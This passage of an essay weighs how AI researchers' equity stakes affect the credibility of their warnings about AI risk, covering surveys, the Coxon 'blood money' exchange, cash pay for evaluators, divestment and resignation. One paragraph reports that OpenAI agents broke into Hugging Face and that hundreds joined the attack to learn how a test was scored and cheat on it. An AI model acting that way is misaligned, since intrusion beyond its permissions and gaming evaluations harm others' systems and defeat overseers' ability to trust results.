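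Money is only one possible reason for the gap. People who already worry about AI may seek jobs at safety-minded companies, and staff there see unreleased models. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning experts had encountered few of the basic ideas in AI safety. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the risks may cause worry or result from it.

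A defender of the marketing theory would find better evidence among professional forecasters. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked about extinction caused by AI before 2100.

| Group | Date | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at AI venues | December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no deadline | 10% |
| Authors at AI venues | October 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no deadline | 5% |
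| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The superforecasters had no obvious financial reason to play down the danger, and their median estimate was about an eighth of the experts'. But they answered before ChatGPT came out, and a good record of forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to an unprecedented event. All such estimates are also fragile. In related work with college graduates, estimates of the risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question came with examples of rare events.

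The survey has its own conflict of interest. The 2023 round was paid for by Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. All three donors were early investors in Anthropic. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that critics have misunderstood the method, perhaps partly because the group had described it too briefly. The funders could have influenced the choice of questions, but it's hard to see how the donors' Anthropic shares would have influenced the answers of academics they didn't pay. The survey series also began five years before Anthropic existed.

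Researchers who take extinction seriously often worry more about other things. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% wanted faster progress over the next five years and 34% wanted slower. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the newest figures, from a poll that Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of roughly 100 researchers, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. The sample is too small and self-selected to settle much, but it doesn't suggest that only people with shares are concerned.

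### What Anthropic told investors

If warnings raised a company's valuation, its prospectus should be full of them, because investors use it to decide what to pay for the shares. Shortly after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would word the end of civilisation as a risk factor.

Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, without naming the company as the cause of the harm. It mostly treats alignment, getting AI systems to do what people want, as an ordinary engineering problem. In his reading, Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company, and it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

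This is more telling because companies usually list every risk their lawyers can think of in a registration statement, since investors can sue if it leaves out something important. A company that thought talk of extinction attracted investors would have had both legal and commercial reasons to write about it at length. Anthropic evidently expected the subject to put investors off, or at least didn't think it would help.

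The filing advertises the power of Anthropic's technology, including AI that helps to build better AI. A company can therefore promote its technology's power without warning of catastrophe, which removes much of the supposed motive for scaring people. A defender of the marketing theory can answer that the frightening message was meant for recruits, customers or politicians, not investors. That may be so, but frightening politicians is a slow and uncertain way to raise a share price. The contrast between the filing and Hubinger's post fits another explanation at least as well, that people with a lot of stock say less about the danger when money is directly at stake.

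### Warnings that cost the speaker money

A statement against interest is one that harms the speaker if people believe it. American courts generally don't let a witness repeat what somebody else said outside court to prove that it's true, but they make an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

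Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher would lose money by warning the public about AI. She warns with probability 0.3 if she believes in the danger and 0.02 if she doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.02 = 15. Another researcher would gain money by warning. He warns with probability 0.6 if he believes in the danger and 0.3 if he doesn't, so the ratio is 2. A listener who hears a warning multiplies the prior odds that the speaker believes in the danger by that speaker's ratio.

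| | She would lose money | He would gain money |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 15 | 2 |
| Chance of sincere belief after the warning, starting from 20% | 79% | 33% |
| Chance of sincere belief after the warning, starting from 50% | 94% | 67% |

His warning is still evidence, since a ratio of 2 is above 1. Even if all its premises are right, the marketing theory therefore supports discounting his warning but not ignoring it. Silence is also evidence. If he says nothing, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.7, or 0.57, and if she says nothing, it is 0.7 to 0.98, or 0.71. His silence is slightly stronger evidence than hers of not being worried, because a warning would pay him.

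The listener presumably cares more about whether AI is dangerous than about what the speaker believes, and how much a warning reveals about the danger depends on how accurate researchers' beliefs are. Suppose 60% of them would believe in the danger if it were real, and 40% even if it weren't. If the danger is real, the researcher who would lose money warns with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.188. If it isn't, she warns with probability 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.132. Her warning is therefore only 1.42 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. For the researcher who would gain, the same calculation gives 1.14.

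A listener who began at 10% would move to 13.7% after her warning and 11.3% after his. Even perfect proof of sincerity could not raise the ratio above 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). If researchers were much better judges, with 90% believing in a real danger and 10% in a false one, her ratio would be 5.7 and his 1.7. The speaker's finances therefore matter most when the speaker is a good judge of the question. A listener learns rather little from finding out that a warning cost the speaker money if nobody has a record of getting that kind of forecast right.

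Psychologists have tested whether people respond to interests in this way. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview with a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded few people when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) found that a politician's speech against industrial pollution persuaded people more if they thought he had a pro-business background or audience. The effect also appears with real political claims. When Adam Berinsky (2017) tested corrections of a false rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels", the most effective one came from a Republican.

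In these experiments, anyone could see which position served the speaker's interest. With AI researchers, working this out often takes a list of holdings and some multiplication. A warning can also bring attention, speaking invitations or a job at a nonprofit, which offset the money lost. Persuading people is also different from being right, and the students who found the criminal convincing had learned nothing new about courts.

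Coxon's case shows the limits of sincerity as support for a warning. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought that giving up his Anthropic shares showed Coxon was willing to make a financial sacrifice for his beliefs. Forlini also thought it protected him from the accusation that he was preaching while waiting for Anthropic to go public, though that protection is incomplete because he still had his OpenAI equity. Giving up the shares also doesn't answer Forlini's main complaint, which was that Coxon offered no documents, no examples of negligence and no proposed law.

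A source's finances matter much less when other people can check the evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated. SMARTmania reports their findings that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it. Other investigators can examine the same records, regardless of who owns shares in which company.

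### Whether shares change what people believe

A person's shares can influence what she sincerely believes. In an experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), pairs of participants read the same papers from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before bargaining, each predicted what a real judge had awarded and earned a bonus for getting close. When participants learned their roles before reading, the motorcyclists' predictions were about $18,600 higher on average than the drivers'. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and the proportion of pairs that failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%.

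The participants had good reason to predict honestly, since their private guesses couldn't influence the judge and they were paid for accuracy. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the evidence. A researcher who receives a large equity grant on joining a company, and spends the next four years reading about its safety, also knows her side before she reads the evidence.

Guy Mayraz (2011) tested a situation closer to a shareholder's. He showed people charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out high and "bakers" if it turned out low, and everyone also earned a bonus for accuracy. Farmers predicted higher prices than bakers, and a larger accuracy bonus didn't reduce the difference. The sums were small, though, and the participants had no expertise, reputation or colleagues to correct them.

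Medicine offers evidence from professionals with more at stake. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 studies that compared drug and device research by funder. Industry-funded research was 27% more likely to report a favourable result and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Rosa Ahn and colleagues (2017) looked at investigators' personal ties to industry, including fees, jobs and stock, in 195 trials. The results were positive in 103 (78%) of the 132 trials whose lead investigators had such ties and in 33 (52%) of the 63 whose lead investigators had none.

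Those differences don't prove that money changed anyone's beliefs. Companies may test more promising drugs and hire better investigators, or pick a weak rival treatment for the comparison, or leave failures unpublished. Still, their direction is consistent, which suggests that people with money in AI companies would tend to understate the danger.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, describes a bias of his own that didn't come from money. For years, until ChatGPT's release, he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that somebody else would fix it in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

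Bengio's account is honest and rather persuasive, but it is his memory of a view he has since abandoned. People who change their minds in the other direction also tend to find their old opinions irrational. Bengio now leads LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, and his letter asks researchers to leave the companies for groups like it. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero in the month of the letter. He therefore has a reason to find the danger urgent, even though he has no shares to protect.

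The high risk estimates from company staff are hard to explain if owning shares makes people understate danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) observes that Altman, Amodei and Musk have all given figures of about 10 to 25% while continuing to build AI. Samuel Marks of Anthropic says that concern rises with seniority, and senior staff usually own the most shares. However, seniority made little difference to concern among the conference authors that Grace and colleagues surveyed.

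One explanation is that the bias affects a different belief. A researcher can accept that AI might kill everyone and keep both her job and her self-respect if she also believes that the race can't be stopped and that the world is safer with her company in it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. He may be right about his work, but Babcock's experiment gives reason to distrust that kind of belief. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much slowing down depends on coordination, since any of them could stop by itself. Anthropic's filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, commits the company to slowing down only if the whole industry does.

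A listener has reason to treat a shareholder's warning that "this could kill us all" differently from her claim that "my company should keep building it," because her stake probably biases her against the first and toward the second.

### Coxon and the "blood money"

In November 2026, Coxon spoke at Stanford with Rob Reich, a political scientist there. Reich asked why he had kept his OpenAI equity if he thought the technology might threaten humanity, and whether keeping it damaged his credibility. NDTV reports that Coxon said he liked money and added, "I agree, it's blood money." When Reich told him that he could take the moral high ground, Coxon agreed, and Reich pointed out that he wasn't doing so. Coxon then said he would donate the shares if he thought it would change anything. Reich suggested that a donation would give him more moral authority, and Coxon answered that Reich could also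 stop asking. Coxon agreed when Reich called this answer a dodge.

Reich was asking about credibility and morality. Many people conclude more from such an exchange. They reason that anyone who truly believed the warning would give up the shares, that Coxon doesn't believe it because he has kept his, and that there is therefore nothing to worry about.

The opening premise is false for many ordinary people. Someone can think that OpenAI endangers the world and also think, correctly, that it will train the same models no matter who owns his shares. He may want the money for his family, or to support himself while he campaigns. Keeping the shares is then selfish at worst, and selfish people can hold true beliefs about danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of sincere believers would keep their shares and 95% of non-believers would. The ratio is 0.84, so someone who thought it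 50% likely that Coxon was sincere would drop to 46% on learning that he had kept his shares.

The last step fails even if the others hold. If Coxon didn't believe his own warning, his testimony would no longer count as evidence, but that wouldn't change what AI systems can do. Similarly, a doctor who smokes may be a hypocrite for telling patients that smoking causes cancer, but the warning is still true.

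Critics can fairly accuse Coxon of hypocrisy on other matters. He urged researchers to think hard about whether to continue their work, and many of them would give up a great deal of money if they stopped. They can reasonably ask why he expects that of them. His defence that a donation would change nothing is also weak, because enough money could pay for some of the safety research he says the world needs. He more or less accepted these criticisms of his conduct.

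### Why not short the market?

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen asks why so few people who fear AI bet on a fall in share prices. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and leaving the rest of their savings invested as usual. A put option gives the holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it pays out when the market drops far enough. Cowen thinks their failure to do this shows that, deep down, they don't expect things to go so badly.

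Cowen was replying to the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to enrich the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. On that view, betting against shares would probably lose money, and if AI did kill everyone, nobody would be alive to collect. Cowen answers that most routes to catastrophe would involve smaller disasters first, during which those bets would make money. Some people who worry about AI think a takeover would come too suddenly for that. In *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen asks how they can see the danger coming if the growing evidence won't persuade anyone else in time.

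That question is a good one for people who predict a series of worsening accidents, but it has less force against Chivers. Suppose $5,000 of options pays $100,000 if the market crashes that year. The options break even on average if the chance of a crash is 5%. Someone who puts extinction at 10% over a decade puts it at about 1% a year. Even if every path to extinction began with a crash, she could expect only $1,000 a year on average from those crashes. To break even, she would also need to believe that survivable crashes had about a 4% chance each year. She might still buy the options as insurance, since money is worth more in a crisis, but declining them hardly proves that she is insincere.

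Shapira argues that a pessimist would value the stock market at about 20 times annual earnings, close to its actual price. A simple formula shows how this could happen. If companies paid out all their earnings, a share would be worth 1 / (*r* − *g*) times this year's earnings, where *r* is the return investors require and *g* is the growth rate. If *r* is 7% and *g* is 2%, the multiple is 20. Adding a 1% yearly risk of extinction lowers it to 16.7. If AI also raises growth by one percentage point, it returns to 20. A person can therefore expect both a boom and a real chance of extinction and still think that shares are priced about right. Shapira concedes that Cowen has a better case on interest rates, which should be high if many people expect either great wealth or no future.

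Others argue that people worried about AI should own shares in AI companies. Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints an essay arguing that an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would probably make its developers very valuable first. By that reasoning, Coxon's OpenAI equity is consistent with his forecast. Critics can't fairly call him insincere both for holding AI shares and for failing to bet against them, unless they have an independent idea of what a sincere person would own.

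### How audiences treat a speaker who profits

Audiences do trust people less when they don't follow their own advice. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) described to participants climate researchers who gave advice on saving energy. Participants found the researchers less credible, and were less inclined to follow the advice, if they heard that the researchers used a lot of energy at home, even though this didn't make the advice any less sound.

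Admitting the fault seems to help. Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2017) found that people dislike hypocrites largely because condemning others implies that the speaker behaves better. A person who condemned something but admitted to sometimes doing it escaped most of the blame. Coxon's "blood money" remark may therefore have hurt him less than an elaborate justification would have.

There seems to be no published experiment on how an AI researcher's shares affect belief in her warnings. The nearest evidence is a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in which about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and far fewer had that confidence in Facebook. The survey took place well before most people had heard of extinction risk from AI, and it asked about trust in those who develop AI rather than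 those who warn about it. Researchers could test the question directly and cheaply by showing several thousand people the same warning and telling them at random that its author had kept, sold or forfeited her shares. Adding checkable evidence to half of the versions would show whether readers respond more to the author's shares or to the evidence.

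## Cash pay, divestment and resignation as remedies

A researcher who discloses her shares still owns them. Stronger remedies are meant to end the financial interest itself. A company can pay its safety staff in cash, a shareholder can sell or give away her shares, and an employee can resign.

The table applies these remedies to the invented researcher two years into her job, when she has 24,000 vested shares and 24,000 unvested, each worth $83. It shows how much she would lose if the share price fell by 20%, and how much future pay she would lose if the company dismissed her.

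| Her position | Loss from a 20% fall | Loss from dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in shares, has sold none | $796,800 | $1,992,000 |
| Paid in shares, has sold the vested ones | $398,400 | $1,992,000 |
| Paid $83,000 a month in cash instead | $0 | $1,992,000 |
| Has resigned, keeps the vested shares | $398,400 | Already given up |
| Has resigned and sold | $0 | Already given up |

Paying a researcher in cash instead of shares ends her interest in the share price, but she would still lose the same two years of pay if she were dismissed. One person's public warning rarely moves a share price, but advice that stops a release might. The case for removing shares is therefore strongest for the few people whose advice determines whether a model is released.

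### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Adam Scholl made that case on the forum LessWrong in September 2024, in a short post called *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. His argument runs as follows:

1. Nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether new models are safe to build and release, receive much of their pay in equity.
2. The equity would probably lose value if their employers stopped building and releasing models.
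3. The people whose job is to sound the alarm therefore risk losing huge sums if they do.
4. Companies could avoid this conflict by paying those people in cash.

The premise about pay is clearly true. The premise about share prices is true if a company stops altogether, but a short delay might cost shareholders little. An evaluator who catches a fault before it causes an accident may even protect the price. Shares probably bias her more against concluding that the company should stop than against finding ordinary faults. The last step is too strong, because an evaluator on a cash salary can still lose her job. She also reports to executives who may own billions of dollars in shares and can overrule her.

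Scholl put the question to Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He thought it affected many employees besides safety staff, and leaders most of all, because they have the most equity and influence. He wrote that refusing equity would remove much of the conflict, though people can also go easy on an employer to protect a cash salary.

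He decided to accept the equity anyway, at least for now. The sum was too large to turn down lightly. He could give some of it away, and he wanted security, the freedom to choose later work and the means to help his family. He said he might give the equity up if his role or his view of the drawbacks changed.

Carlsmith was less sure what the general rule should be. A company could pay everyone in cash, or only its safety staff, while keeping their total pay in line with other people's. He worried that paying safety staff less would lead good researchers who cared about both safety and money to choose jobs improving the models' capabilities. He had the same worry about informal pressure on safety staff to turn down equity, since turning it down is a very large pay cut when equity is most of the package.

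This objection doesn't apply to cash pay at the same level, but that level is hard to define when a share price is climbing. If a company had replaced an evaluator's 1,000 shares a month with cash at the price of Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer, she would have received $25,910 a month. By the listing in November, a colleague's 1,000 shares were worth $83,000. Her deal would have been fair in April, but seven months later she would have been earning less than a third of her colleague's pay. The company could raise her cash pay as the shares rose, but then she would again have an interest in the share price.

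Another Anthropic employee in the discussion doubted that equity affected his judgement much. He had argued internally for things that would cost the company money and couldn't recall thinking about his shares at the time. He suspected that his colleagues, his status and the pleasure of being in the know influenced him far more. Someone made the fair reply that people don't notice everything that influences them, as experiments on self-serving judgement would predict. But if he is right, cash pay would remove the influence of equity and leave these larger ones in place.

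One commenter suggested a reason to keep the shares. Colleagues may listen more to an employee who asks them to delay a release if she can tell them that she will lose money along with them. The commenter thought this worked only inside a company. The public struggles to tell what a company's interests are, so someone speaking to the public does better to have no stake.

No frontier developer appears to have adopted Scholl's proposal. Anthropic bars outside evaluators from holding its equity, but the rule doesn't cover employees who do similar work. Individuals have made their own arrangements. When Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI in 2023, he took a salary of one dollar and no equity, terms few people could afford in a full-time job.

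### What auditors may not own

Accountants who audit listed companies have been banned for decades from owning shares in their clients. Under American securities rules, an audit firm is not independent if anyone on the audit team, or that person's spouse or dependant, owns even one share in the client. The ban also covers the team's superiors and the partners in the lead partner's office. An auditor who inherits shares in a client must dispose of them within 30 days of both knowing about them and having the right to do so.

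A ban on shareholdings needs enforcement, even among auditors. In January 2000, a review ordered by the Securities and Exchange Commission found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers. Almost half of the firm's 2,698 American partners had admitted to at least one. An AI developer might find such a ban easier to apply, because most people are less likely to forget a grant of AI shares worth millions than a small holding in a spouse's account.

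The ban also leaves auditors with a financial interest in their clients, who pay their fees. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000 and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Those fees gave it a reason to keep Enron happy, even without shares in the company. Outside AI evaluators who take no money from developers avoid that problem, though they still need developers to give them access.

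Scholl's risk evaluators are employees, and the auditor rule doesn't cover a client's own accountants, who often own its shares. Risk-control staff at banks are a closer comparison. European rules require a bank to set their pay independently of the results of the business units they check. A bank can comply even if those staff still benefit from its overall success. An AI developer that applied the same idea would pay its evaluators for careful work and not tie their bonuses to the success of a launch, but it would have to go further to remove their financial interest in the share price.

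### Refusing to invest and selling up

Cash pay doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by shares people already have. The simplest way to avoid that conflict is never to acquire the shares. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans, or taking part in something he believed would increase the risk of catastrophe. He also feared that a stake would bias his thinking and speech in Anthropic's favour.

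He explained this to Jaan Tallinn, who did invest. Tallinn accepted that it was fair to criticise someone worried about AI for investing in it, but argued that Anthropic's founders would have raised the money elsewhere and that his returns pay for AI safety work, which he thinks the world needs most if AI advances quickly. He conceded that the plan works badly if catastrophe comes soon, because he can't easily turn shares in start-ups into grants.

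Tallinn's point about other investors is a persuasive reply to the charge that he helped create Anthropic, but it doesn't address Dai's worry that owning the shares could bias the owner. Dai gave up the possible returns, including any he might have given away, and in exchange nobody has to wonder whether a financial stake in Anthropic affects his view of the company.

In 2024 the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's centre was a sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors. That July he helped launch Gray Swan, a company selling tools to assess the risks of AI systems. Opponents pointed out that the company might profit from the bill, perhaps as one of the auditors. Hendrycks divested his stake within weeks. He told the news site TechCrunch that he wanted to send a clear signal, and he challenged the venture capitalists opposing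 the bill to sell their own AI holdings.

After Hendrycks sold his stake in Gray Swan, his critics could no longer say that the bill would make his shares more valuable, though they could still say that he wanted his cause, his organisation and his former partners to succeed. The sale also had no bearing on whether the bill was good, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 for reasons unrelated to Gray Swan. Selling was costly for Hendrycks, and the investors on the other side mostly kept their stakes, but it probably made people more willing to listen to the rest of his case.

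Someone with shares in a private developer often can't follow his example, because the company may refuse to approve a buyer and may not arrange a tender offer for years. If the company agrees, she can sometimes give the shares to charity or hand them back. Handing them back ends her interest at once, but she loses their full value, and every other shareholder's portion of the company grows slightly. If Jacob Coxon returned his OpenAI equity to the company in protest, the people he criticised would become marginally richer. A sale or a gift to charity would not have this effect.

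Giving shares to a relative is easier and achieves much less. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. The founder no longer owns the shares, but he presumably still wants his sister to profit from them. Bak-Coleman finds that no specific question on a checklist used by AI evaluators would catch this arrangement.

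Moving equity into a foundation raises a milder version of the same problem. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved a stake of at most 0.8% of Anthropic into a nonprofit. A 0.8% stake would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. They can't spend that money on themselves, but how much they can give to causes they care about still depends on Anthropic's value.

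Selling also brings a tax bill, which can take more than a third of an early employee's gain in California. Congress lets executive branch officials who must sell to avoid a conflict postpone the tax if they get a certificate of divestiture and put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. A researcher who leaves a developer for a nonprofit evaluator has no such option, even if her new job requires as much independence.

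Nobody can easily get rid of every financial interest in AI, because broad stock market funds hold large amounts of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Transformer's ban on AI investments exempts these funds, which seems a sensible limit. A report on one developer might matter a great deal to someone with a million dollars in its shares, but it would hardly change the value of a pension invested in a broad fund.

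### Blind trusts and recusal

A blind trust is meant to help owners who don't want to choose between their investments and their jobs. The owner transfers the assets to an independent trustee, who buys and sells without telling her what the trust holds. Once the trustee has replaced the original investments, the owner doesn't know which companies she is invested in, so she can't favour them.

A researcher who puts 24,000 Anthropic shares into a blind trust knows what it held at the start, so she will still have a good idea of how a safety warning would affect her wealth. Under the American rules for officials, an official therefore has a conflict over each original asset until the trustee reports that it has been sold or is worth less than $1,000. The rules also generally require that the trustee be free to sell the assets, so shares under a lock-up would need special approval.

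A trust can still protect a researcher from accusations that she timed a sale around a secret incident, because the trustee makes the decisions. If the trustee sells all her shares and buys a wide range of investments, the conflict ends, but she could achieve the same result by selling the shares herself and buying an index fund.

Recusal lets owners keep their shares but removes them from decisions that affect those shares. It can be partial, as in the example Bak-Coleman gives of the main American heart associations. They let an expert with a relevant financial tie discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. They also count ties to companies with competing products as relevant. This keeps the expert's knowledge available, but a persuasive expert can still influence how others vote.

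Recusal is hard to apply inside a frontier developer, because if every employee with equity withdrew from decisions about releasing a model, hardly anyone who understood it would remain. A company could instead reserve the final decision for people without shares, as OpenAI tried to do in 2019. It allowed only a minority of its nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

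Three of the four directors who removed Sam Altman in November 2023 had no equity in OpenAI. Its employees had equity and were waiting for a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board reversed its decision, and Altman was back within five days. Equity was only one motive, since many of them were loyal to him or thought the directors had explained themselves badly. Still, directors without equity needed employees who had it to carry out their decision.

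### Resigning

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio's fellow Turing Award winner, left Google in the spring of 2023. He was 75 and told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He also wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on Google's business, which he felt he couldn't do while it was paying him. When the New York Times gave some readers the impression that he had left to attack Google, he corrected it and said the company had acted very responsibly. He told the BBC that his praise of Google would be more credible if he no longer worked there.

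Hinton's reasons for leaving Google concerned his employment there, so resigning addressed them directly. Once he had left, he could criticise or praise the company without embarrassing an employer. He could explain his departure without calling Google reckless, and he never urged everyone else there to resign.

In October 2026, Bengio called on people who put safety first to leave the frontier developers. He accepted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because slowing it sometimes conflicts with the work's main purpose of making the next model easier to ship. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and focused on making their own part of it safe.

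Bengio repeated the advice after Anthropic's listing had made many of its staff rich. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said that AI researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing, and that even safety staff contribute to the danger in some ways. Although the interviewer had brought up the money, Bengio talked about the work, so on his view a safety researcher who took no equity would still have a reason to leave.

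People who stay can reply that their influence depends on working there. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents involving their models, partly in response to the July letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers. This is decent evidence that insiders can change what a company does, at least when there are many of them. The incidents alone might have led to the pauses, though, and both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

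Carlsmith also argued that a developer can do things outsiders can't, such as publishing credible evidence of danger from its own models. He was wary of counting on Anthropic to take such steps when they would seriously hurt its business. He had negotiated the right to publish on most subjects without the company's approval, and said that losing the ability to write freely would be a strong reason to leave. Someone who sets such a condition in advance is less likely to keep finding reasons to stay.

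Resignations could also make a company less careful if only the worried people leave, because the remaining staff and any replacements would be more comfortable with the race. Losing the worried staff would be a real loss if they could delay a dangerous release, but Bengio's argument is much stronger if they mostly helped releases go ahead with better documentation.

The argument from information has weakened a little since October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions. They can therefore see much of what an insider sees without having an insider's equity. But SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it,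 so the staff have gained information without much authority.

### Joe Benton's move to METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 and announced that he would join METR. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety. He doubted that politicians would slow AI down while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside them. He wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

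Benton's post doesn't mention shares. Anyone who stays past Anthropic's vesting cliff would normally leave with some, but there seems to be no public statement of whether he had any or, if so, whether he kept or sold them. METR's public summary of its conflict policy doesn't say whether new staff must sell shares in a former employer.

A researcher who moves from Anthropic to METR normally keeps her vested shares, and if METR pays less, her financial security may depend on them more than before. Moving also doesn't erase her ties to her former manager. Benton's was Evan Hubinger, and in the post Benton defends Hubinger's sincerity about the danger.

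Anthropic's condition that evaluators hold no equity would bar a former employee who still has shares from the team that evaluates the company. The lock-up requires her to keep most of them into 2027. METR could wait to assign her to Anthropic, or ask her to give up what might be most of her savings. A strict rule would therefore deprive METR of help from the people who know the company best.

The evaluators' checklist that Bak-Coleman criticises would miss the job change. Staff state whether they work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the previous week can truthfully answer no. He contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. By that standard, Benton's time at Anthropic would count until August 2030. Auditors follow a narrower rule, under which someone who joins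 from a client can't help audit any period when she worked there.

Moving her to other companies' evaluations would not remove the conflict, because she could also profit from a damning report on one of Anthropic's rivals. Until she can sell her Anthropic shares, she has a conflict of interest over every frontier developer METR might ask her to evaluate.
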